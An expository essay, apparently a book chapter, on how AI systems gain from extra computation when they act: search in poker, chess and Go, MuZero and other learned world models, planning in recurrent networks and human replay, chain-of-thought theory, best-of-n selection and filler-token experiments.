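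Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, often cites poker as evidence for the value of computing before acting. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that an earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as a unit). He also credits the 2017 paper for a chart of how play improves with planning in a medium-sized poker game. Comparing Claudico's match with Libratus's can't isolate the effect of search, because Libratus also benefited from two more years of other work. The chart is better evidence because it makes the comparison within one game.

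Podcast notes in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* give a much larger ratio than Jones found, with one unit of computation at the time of use equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 units of model size. But model size is a different quantity from training computation, and the value of search depends on the game and on how good the stored strategy already is. Search can correct a lot in a poker strategy that treats many different situations as the same, but little in a Hex network that already plays almost perfectly. I wouldn't apply either ratio to another kind of system without measuring it there.

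Search in poker also came to need much less computation. Libratus always searched to the end of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) says this took too much computation in the first half of a hand. The newer method stops earlier, uses orders of magnitude less computation and beat the previous top programs. It can't give each position where it stops a single value, as a chess program does, because the value depends on how both players would play from there. As *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) explains, the search instead lets each player choose among several prepared strategies for the rest of the game, which prevents overly optimistic plans. Pluribus, a later program that beat human experts, planned for 20 seconds or more per hand on 28 processor cores.

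### When deeper search makes play worse

Search can also do harm for reasons other than hidden information. Most chess programs before AlphaZero used minimax search, which works back from the evaluations at the end of each line of play, assuming that each player picks the best available move. Deeper minimax search usually improves play, but in the 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which it made play worse, an effect known as look-ahead pathology.

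A small calculation shows how searching deeper can make a program's choices worse. Suppose every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move, and every won position has exactly one winning move. An evaluator labels positions "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. From a won position, a program that looks one move ahead compares the labels of the two resulting positions and picks at random if they match. It chooses the wrong move 10% of the time. This error rate rises to 14% when the program looks two moves ahead, 17% at three moves, 23% at four and 27% at five.

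The errors accumulate because minimax counts a position as won if even one move from it is labelled favourable. A lost position is therefore recognised as lost only if the evaluator labels every move from it correctly. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with two moves and 65% with ten.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that the effect is strongest when the game has many moves per position, neighbouring positions tend to have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. The second condition makes a large difference in the example. If the program still has one good move at the start, but both moves win in every later won position, looking five moves ahead reduces the error from 10% to 0.3%.

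Real games rarely meet all these conditions. For example, a chess player who is a rook ahead usually has several good moves and is still ahead after most of them. Nau and colleagues did find the effect in some parts of chess and in some versions of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, but it was not widespread.

Silver and colleagues suggest in their AlphaZero paper that Monte Carlo tree search handles a neural network's errors better than minimax does, because it averages the values below each move. Errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest ones up to the root. This may help explain why AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, although the two programs differed in many other ways.

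Averaging can't remove an error that all the positions share. A fortress in chess is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through, so the game is a draw even if one player has many more pieces. Suppose a value network scores every position in the fortress at 0.6 for the stronger side. The average is 0.6 whether the search runs 10 simulations or 10,000. Only a line that reaches the end of the game brings in a correct score, and in a fortress this can take dozens of moves. The selection rule may also keep returning to such positions because the network scores them highly, which is a form of over-optimisation.

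Training a better evaluator is a more direct remedy. In one example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

### Strong play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to reproduce Stockfish's chess evaluations. It reached grandmaster strength without searching, by playing the move it rated highest. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched to produce those evaluations.

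In positions that were already won, the network could keep moving without giving checkmate, because many moves, including ones that make no progress, may have a winning chance of nearly 100%. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move when the five best moves were all rated above 99%. Schultz and colleagues did without this help by also training their model to output the move that the engine had chosen.

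The tournament by Schultz and colleagues suggests that strong searchless players have learned much of what search finds but can still benefit from it. They estimated a rating of 2,926 for Ruoss and colleagues' network and 2,923 for their own model without search. With 2,000 simulations per move, their model's rating rose to 3,209.

Other programs became strong without using search, even in training. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, which reached human expert level at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. Existing search methods couldn't handle the game because the hidden pieces have too many possible arrangements.

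A more recent example is Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players also see only part of the board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer for seven days on four graphics processors, with winning or losing as the only reward. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial against the public and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Evidently, a program can reach superhuman play without search in some games that call for long plans. These results don't show how much stronger either program would be with a suitable search.

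### Look-ahead in a fixed number of layers

A network may work out future moves even in a single pass. Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network without the search. They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

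In one test, researchers replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with those from a different position and measured how much this reduced the odds of the correct move. The effect was small for most squares but unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the best line. In another test, they blocked a single connection through which the network's attention passes information between such squares, and the odds of the correct move again fell sharply. The network therefore uses information about future moves when it chooses the current move.

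Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they say might be called search. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. The network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different distances, but how it did this varied greatly from one position to another.

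Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, where the network ends up giving the correct move only a small probability. It concluded that learned preferences can override look-ahead. In Monte Carlo tree search, the prior loses influence as visits accumulate, but a single pass through the network can't keep evaluating a neglected move until the move's value outweighs the initial preference.

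The number of layers in Leela's network also limits how much it can compute in one pass, however long the tactical puzzle is. The tree search around the network can use more time because each simulation runs the network on a different position and adds the result to the search tree. Given enough time, the search can follow a forced sequence that is too long for the network to work out in one pass.

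## Agents that simulate what would happen if they acted

A chess program can look ahead because its programmers gave it the rules, which determine the position after every move. A robot, or a program learning a video game, usually has no such rules and must learn from experience how its surroundings respond. It can store this knowledge in a world model, m, which predicts the next state s′ and the reward r from the current state s and an action a:

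(s′, r) = m(s, a)

The agent can then feed each predicted state back into the model with another action. The resulting sequence is a simulated future, or rollout.

A rollout contains no new observations, but it can apply general knowledge to one action in one situation. Suppose a network has trained on thousands of Sokoban levels and learned to predict where a box ends up after a push. In an unfamiliar level, the part of the network that chooses moves may still favour a push that traps a box. Simulating that push predicts where the box would end up, and the agent can use this prediction before it acts.

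Besides the model, the agent needs a way to choose which actions to simulate and a way to use the results. A longer simulation doesn't help unless it informs the agent's choice. Suppose a driver with a good model of the traffic can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. Simulating two hours of the bridge route instead of one doesn't show which route is faster. Simulating both routes to the destination does, but this only saves time if the driver then takes the faster one.

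### Errors in a simulated future

A learned model makes mistakes, and an early mistake affects the rest of the rollout because the model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 10-step rollout is entirely right 60% of the time and a 20-step rollout 36% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a wrong background colour, but a box in the wrong place can make the rest of the rollout useless.

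An agent can avoid long rollouts by stopping after n steps and estimating the value of the last state. It then scores the rollout as

r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(n) + γⁿ v(s(n))

where v estimates all the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The best length depends on how accurate the model and the value estimate are. Suppose that judging the present state directly gives an error of 10 points. Each simulated step reduces this error by a fifth, because later states are easier to judge, but adds half a point of model error. If the errors add up, the total after n steps is

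10 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5n

The error falls from 10 without simulation to 5.8 after five steps and reaches its lowest value, 5.6, at seven. After 20 steps it is 10.1, slightly worse than without simulation. With a perfect model, the second term would be zero and longer rollouts would always be better.

Simulating more plans can also do harm, because an agent that picks the best-looking plan tends to pick one that the model overrates. If 100 plans are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 2.5 on average. Optimising against an imperfect reward model causes the same problem.

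### Learning how to read a rollout

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns how much to rely on its model. Before every move, the agent simulates one rollout starting with each available action. A small network that imitates the agent chooses the later actions. An LSTM then condenses each rollout into a list of numbers. The agent uses these lists and the output of an ordinary network, whose only input is the current board, to choose its move.

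In Sokoban, agents with longer rollouts did better. Three steps were clearly better than one, five were better than three, and 15 were better than five, with the 15-step agents solving over 90% of levels. Solving a level takes about 50 moves, but a much shorter rollout can still help, for example by revealing an irreversible push. However, each rollout length had its own training run, so this comparison doesn't show what a trained agent would gain from longer rollouts.

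The agent also does more computation than an ordinary network, which alone could have explained its success. To test this, Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with one that returned the present board at every step. This control agent had the same design, number of trainable weights and amount of computation, but it did far worse in Sokoban. Results were mixed in MiniPacman, a small maze game with ghosts. In a version that rewarded hunting the ghosts, the simulating agent scored 334 and the control 33, but in the regular version the control did slightly better, scoring 919 to the simulating agent's 859.

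Learning to interpret rollouts also protected the agent from model errors. The agent did about as well with a poor world model, whose predictions left out some objects and duplicated others, as it did with a good one. A simpler agent that chose actions by their simulated returns failed badly with the same poor model. Weber and colleagues infer that the full agent learned to use the early, more accurate part of each rollout and ignore the rest.

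In another test, a trained agent did get more computing time. Using a nearly perfect model, it played whole levels in simulation, with up to ten retries, and carried out a successful sequence of actions if it found one. This raised its success rate from 87% to 95%. If each attempt had an independent 87% chance of success, the agent would almost never fail ten times in a row, so the remaining failures must have come from levels on which it kept failing. The method used about 4,000 simulated steps per level, compared with about 100,000 for a Monte Carlo tree search with the same success rate.

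### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero combines a learned model with a tree search like AlphaZero's. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three networks. One turns the observations into an internal state. A second updates that state for each hypothetical move and predicts the reward, and a third outputs the prior and the value that guide the search. Training scores only the predicted rewards, priors and values, over five hypothetical moves. The model therefore doesn't have to predict the next board or picture, and it can ignore details that don't affect play.

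MuZero's second network is recurrent and runs one iteration for each hypothetical move. Running more iterations along a single line of moves only extends the prediction further ahead. MuZero's play improves because the search runs this network along many lines and compares them.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules. In Go, it also matched a search that used a perfect model when both had up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari games, where scores rose slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in these games. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, when it just follows the network's prior over actions, so training had already taught the network much of what the search would find.

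An inaccurate model can still be useful. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero's internal states in two board games and three Atari games and found that the model became less accurate over longer rollouts. MuZero still played well because the search corrected errors as it went on.

### Planning during training and afterwards

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much of MuZero's skill depends on search when it acts. They trained versions of MuZero that used search in different ways on eight tasks: three Atari-style games, Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks controlling a simulated body. During training, search can give the network better moves to imitate. It can also choose better moves while the agent practises, which leads the agent into more useful situations. They scored each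 version on a scale where 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one-step look-ahead to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both uses during training | 90.3 |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100 |

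Search after training accounted for only about 10 of the 53 points between the simplest version and full MuZero. It mattered much more in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. During training, even shallow search was useful. Networks trained with trees only two moves deep did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go.

The researchers then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, except in Go. The usual 10 to 50 simulations had improved scores by 7.4 points over no search. With 625, scores were typically 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Scores still improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman.

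Errors in the world model can't be the only reason for the small gains. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, 25 to 625 simulations raised scores by only about 2 points over the baseline. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information that players don't have, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

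Breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those with high priors, performed very badly even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulated steps are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but this was much worse than following the prior without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions the agent rarely takes, so a bad move can receive a high value.

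Search was also a poor substitute for varied training. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes gained slightly from search on new mazes, but their scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. With the real simulator, they gained more, and their scores did not decline until 3,125 simulations. Even then, they scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new task.

### Where MuZero's model fails

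*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of MuZero's learned model with real outcomes in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted total reward accurately for short sequences of actions and less accurately for longer ones, even when MuZero would normally choose those actions. The errors were larger for sequences it would rarely choose. On the pole and landing tasks, early versions of the model also misjudged the better strategies that the same agent learned later. A deeper search using such a model may never find a better strategy, because the model predicts that the strategy will do badly.

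To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by random simulated play. When they also removed the prior, the search failed completely on the landing task and in Breakout. When they kept the prior, enough search improved on the network's own choices in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than search with a perfect model did. It did not help in Breakout. Search did help the full MuZero in Breakout, so the value network was probably responsible for that gain.

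Besides saving time, the prior keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. This may help explain why longer searches can hurt performance. As in AlphaZero, the prior loses influence as visits accumulate, and the search moves to actions whose outcomes the learned model predicts poorly.

### Learning what to simulate

MuZero follows a hand-written rule to choose which actions to simulate, whereas the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to choose them. Before every real move, the agent takes 19 steps in its learned world model. At each step it chooses an action and decides whether to return to the present situation. It must return after five steps in a row, because longer predictions may be inaccurate.

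The agent then chooses a real move using a summary of its simulations, which includes the average and highest returns after each action and the number of times it tried that action. Only real rewards count in training, so the agent isn't rewarded for plans that succeed only in the model. When Chung and colleagues removed both this summary and the agent's own memory, the agent failed to learn to plan because it couldn't recall its earlier simulations.

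In Sokoban, planning with the model still produced much better play at the end of training than the network's choices alone. Agents trained with nine simulated steps per move did as well as those trained with 19, whereas earlier work with Monte Carlo tree search had needed 2,000 simulations to do well. The agent also learned to abandon a simulated sequence of moves once it reached an irreversible state.

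Using the simulated steps raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 102% to 261%, where 100% is human performance. It gave no advantage in Q*bert, where the player makes a real choice only once every five or more actions. A five-step rollout in that game covers a single decision, so it doesn't show what the next decision would lead to.

### World models for robots and language agents

A short rollout can replace a long one only if the score at its end is a good guide to what follows. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner simulated candidate actions five steps ahead and chose those whose predicted states came closest to a target state. Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself made every prediction exact, but success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to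 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped.

The problem was the score, because getting closer to the target isn't always progress. The arm may first have to move its gripper into position to grasp an object. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the distance over which the planner could choose well, but longer rollouts did. With distant goals, planning purely in simulation succeeded in 23% of attempts, and planning again after new observations raised this to 30%. Simulating as far as the goal gave 47%, and nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration gave 76%. The model was also used to choose between eight actions proposed by another robot policy, which raised that policy's success rate from 65% to 77%.

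A model must rank actions correctly from the same starting point to choose well. Ordinary records can't test this, because they contain only the action the agent took. *MA-WAM* (2026) describes a direct test for teams of agents. Researchers reset a simulator to the same state for each of eight candidates and carried out each one for eight steps. The learned model ranked pairs of candidates correctly 58% to 74% of the time across five settings, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the best of the eight more often than chance in four of the five settings.

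*One Life to Learn* (2025) reports a similar but much smaller test of a world model made of symbolic rules. In each of three scenarios, including one about whether to fight zombies immediately, the model simulated two plans and correctly predicted which would earn more reward, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

Language models can also simulate the results of their actions. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), an agent works through several candidate courses of action while a world model predicts what it would observe after each step. The world model then scores the predicted outcomes, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring candidate. With GPT-5.4, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised the success rate from 52% to 79% on one benchmark and from 52% to 65% on AppWorld, a set of tasks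 in simulated everyday apps. If the attempts had been independent and selection had been perfect, 16 candidates would have brought both rates close to 100%. So the candidates must often contain the same mistakes, or the world model must often give the highest score to the wrong one.

More simulation also slows an agent down. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a developer's report on industrial robots, gives a success score of 0.962 with one rollout and 0.996 with 30. The time per step rose from 0.31 to 9.2 seconds, and the developer used only two rollouts in its main evaluations.

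### A recurrent network that decides when to simulate

The agents described so far simulate before every move or on a fixed schedule. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network to decide at each point whether to simulate or act. The network had 20 seconds in each 4 × 4 maze. Every time it reached the hidden goal, it received a reward and restarted from a random square, so it could earn more by finding short routes back to the goal.

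A physical step took 400 milliseconds of this time, and a rollout of up to eight imagined steps took 120. A rollout was therefore worth its cost if it shortened the route by at least 0.3 steps on average. To produce one, the network drew actions from its own policy and predicted where they would lead. It then received the imagined actions, and a signal for whether they had reached the goal, as extra input to its next update:

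h(t+1) = f(h(t), x, rollout result)

The weights stayed fixed, so the result could affect behaviour only through the state h.

Suppose the network is most likely to go right, but a rollout to the right fails to reach the goal. The next update makes going right less likely. Because the network draws its rollouts from the same policy, the next rollout is also more likely to try another direction. Jensen and colleagues confirmed the first effect by giving the network either a successful or an unsuccessful rollout from the same state. The first imagined action became more likely after a successful rollout and less likely after an unsuccessful one.

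The researchers then made the network do a fixed number of rollouts before setting off. Its routes became shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. When they ran the same iterations but set the rollout result to zero, the improvement was much smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the network had always received this result in training, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the simulated outcomes.

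Without these outcomes, the network would repeat the same update on the same view of the maze, and nothing in its training made repetition alone improve the route. A rollout gives the network the predicted outcomes of particular actions, which it could already work out but had not yet used to choose an action. DRC doesn't need this extra input because its ordinary update already extends routes and removes those that fail.

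The network simulated less as training went on, and smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones. Rollouts thus seem to compensate when the network hasn't learned to answer immediately through amortised computation.

### Thinking times and replay in the brain

Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to 94 people. Both the people and the network paused for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new route. People's thinking times had a correlation of only 0.19 with the network's probability of starting a rollout, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone had a correlation of 0.27. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, still above chance, so the network explains slightly more of the variation in human pauses than distance does alone. The network needed eight million training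 episodes, while people could do the task after reading the instructions.

The rollouts also resemble replay in rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire when a rat is in particular places. While the rat stands still, they can fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 37 sessions, between which the walls and the goal changed. The replayed paths tended to avoid the current walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. The rats' next step also matched the first step of a replay more often when that replay reached the goal.

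This doesn't show that replay caused the choice, because a rat that already intended to go the right way might also replay the right path. The researchers therefore looked at successive replays while the rat stayed still. The third replay was more likely to reach the goal than the first, as expected if each replay improves the next. But the rats may have been less likely to replay again after a success, which could produce part of this trend.

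Replay probably has functions besides planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After feedback on the choice, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently, which may help preserve the memory of those paths.

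### How far ahead people look

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes an experiment in which people had to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, which required planning up to eight gems ahead. The study concludes that people adapt their planning depth to the problem.

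Looking ahead is harder against an opponent. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) modelled how experienced people play this game as a tree search guided by a value estimate. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* adapts their model to represent an expert. With its search length set to the average estimated from players with hours of practice, the model expands its tree 636 times per move, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. To model people who are new to a game, the paper argues for a simpler value estimate and shallower simulation.

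These depths are inferred from the moves people chose. A player who judges positions well may find a strong move with little look-ahead, so a model with a poor value estimate could overestimate how far ahead that player searched.

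## Language models that reason in writing before they answer

A language model can also use more computing time by writing out its working before it answers. Given the problem 6 × (38 + 47), it may write 38 + 47 = 85, then 6 × 85 = 510, before answering 510. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

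### The text as a recurrent state

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through the same layers. If f is the model and text(k) is the question followed by the first k tokens of working, then

text(k+1) = text(k) · f(text(k))

where the dot means that the new token joins the end of the text. The same weights run at every step, and each step starts from the result of the last, so this is a recurrent process whose state is the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, likewise describe each written token as a kind of recurrent state.

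A model that reasons in writing adds to its text without erasing anything, unlike a looped transformer, which overwrites its state at every loop. The model can therefore still attend to the 85 in the example a thousand tokens later. The text can also record failed attempts. If the model writes that x = 4 doesn't work because one side of the equation would be odd, later steps can use that line to avoid trying 4 again. But mistakes stay in the text too, and they can influence later steps even after the model writes a correction.

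Writing also lets a model send results back to its first layer. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layer below it computed for the current and earlier tokens, so a result from the top layer can't reach the bottom layer unless the model writes it down. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of dependent computation before it writes a token, but each written token lets another 60 layers build on the result. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while a loop inside the model passes on thousands of numbers.

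### What written steps let a transformer compute

Suppose five cups hold balls of different colours, and a list describes a hundred swaps, each between two cups. Someone who writes down the arrangement after every swap can follow the list easily. A transformer that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. Under a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, no such transformer can do this for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

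Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the written steps add, depending on how their number grows with the length n of the problem.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that split into many parts to be solved side by side |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
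| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

The second row allows very few steps, because log n only doubles, from about 10 to 20, when n grows from a thousand to a million. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which this many steps would help.

Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer. Each token stands for one step of the machine, and attention retrieves what the machine stored earlier. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly altered layers. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result for transformers that calculate with limited precision. With a chain of thought, these transformers can solve inherently serial problems using a constant number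 of layers, where they would otherwise need many more.

This theory predicts that writing helps most when a question requires a series of steps that build on earlier ones. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* found roughly this pattern in an analysis of more than 100 papers and in its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking models to reason in writing gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Recalling a fact usually involves few intermediate results to write down.

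### One long chain, many attempts or a guided search

A language model can use extra tokens to write one longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps use earlier ones, or to make many independent attempts at the same question, with one answer then selected. Guided search combines the two by extending several partial solutions and dropping the weaker ones. To compare partial solutions, it needs a process reward model, which scores individual steps, because an outcome reward model scores only complete solutions.

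A long chain of reasoning can build on a partial result, but it can also carry an early mistake to the end. Independent attempts start afresh, so neither a mistake nor a discovery in one affects the others. A guided search can continue a good beginning in several ways, provided its evaluator can identify one.

When a model attempts a question many times, the chance that at least one answer is right differs from the chance of choosing a right one. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time, independently of the others, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The program then picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all the answers if there are none.

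| Attempts | At least one answer is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 66% |

After eight attempts, more computing time brings almost no benefit. Out of every 100 attempts, the checker accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones on average, so an accepted answer is right about 66% of the time, however many attempts the program makes. If the program instead picked the answer that a learned evaluator scored highest, more attempts could even lower accuracy through over-optimisation. The 66% limit doesn't apply to a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof.

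A majority vote returns the most frequent answer and needs no checker. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote will almost certainly be right with enough attempts. But if 30% are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though nearly every large batch contains the right answer.

The difference between one attempt and many also matters when judging what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it raised the chance of a right answer on one attempt, but that the original model caught up when both had many attempts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and the dispute that followed. For example, suppose the original model is right 5% of the time on each of two questions,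 while the trained model is right 90% of the time on one and never on the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the original 5%. With 100 attempts per question, the original model almost certainly finds both answers, while the trained model finds only one.

The original model's advantage is useful only if something can pick out the one right answer in 20. In other experiments in the survey, trained models produced solutions that the original never did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning seems to extend a model's abilities when earlier training has already taught the basic skills it combines.

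### Dots in place of reasoning

A written chain of reasoning might help because of its content, or only because the model runs more passes before it answers. Researchers can test which is true by replacing the chain with meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots. Like the Sokoban network's thinking steps, the dots add computation but no information about the problem. In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common questions with dots than when they answered directly.

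In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens, such as a row of dots. They trained a small four-layer model on a task called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

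With 12 strings of three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it reached 66%, close to random, despite training for five times as long. With only six strings, it could learn the task either way. Each dot gives the model another position where it can add one pair of strings in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third string that completes the sum. At the final position, the model checks whether it found a match at any of the dots.

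None of these additions depends on another, so the model can do them at the same time. Tracking the cups is different because each arrangement depends on the previous one. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. In the theory, even many dots don't take a transformer beyond the class of problems it can solve without writing, although they probably let it solve more problems within that class.

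Learning to use the dots was also difficult. Half of the successful model's training examples had written chains that listed the sums of pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs.

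More recent language models benefit from such filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) describe tests by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions linking three facts from 18% to 34%. They also tested two models with public weights. The table shows percentage accuracy without filler and with either dots or a counting sequence as filler.

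| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add a given one | 54 → 72 | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Find a name and give one of its letters | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve linked equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The gain levelled off and then declined with very long filler. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and scrambled counting or alphabet sequences helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition, so not all large models have this ability.

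To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues translated the model's internal numbers at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. If the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 would tend to appear at the early dots, 6 at later ones, and the sum, 80, in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts usually still appeared but the sum was missing.

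Transplanting the stored results at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer outright. The dots therefore carry information that affects the answer but doesn't determine it alone, since the model usually didn't switch to the first question's answer.

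The experiment compared dots with written reasoning on the linked equations. Suppose ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the question asks for 3da − 79. A written chain gives da = 81 and then 243 − 79 = 164, and each value appears inside the model just before the model writes it. With dots, the values appeared in deeper and deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. The dots therefore seem to give a single pass more positions to compute in, and not to replace a chain of written steps.

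*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers a different explanation for such gains. It argues that long meaningless sequences shift the model's internal activity on the meaningful tokens in a way that makes key information easier to use. It also reports improvements from redistributing this activity directly, without filler. A general shift can't explain why dots transplanted from one question bring in that question's answer, so it can't fully account for Brauer and colleagues' results. It could still contribute to the gains, especially on tasks that nobody has tested with transplants.

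### Making a model continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested whether a model's answers improve when it is made to reason for longer. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 difficult questions, with worked reasoning from a Gemini model. Whenever their model was about to end its reasoning, they could block the end marker and add the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

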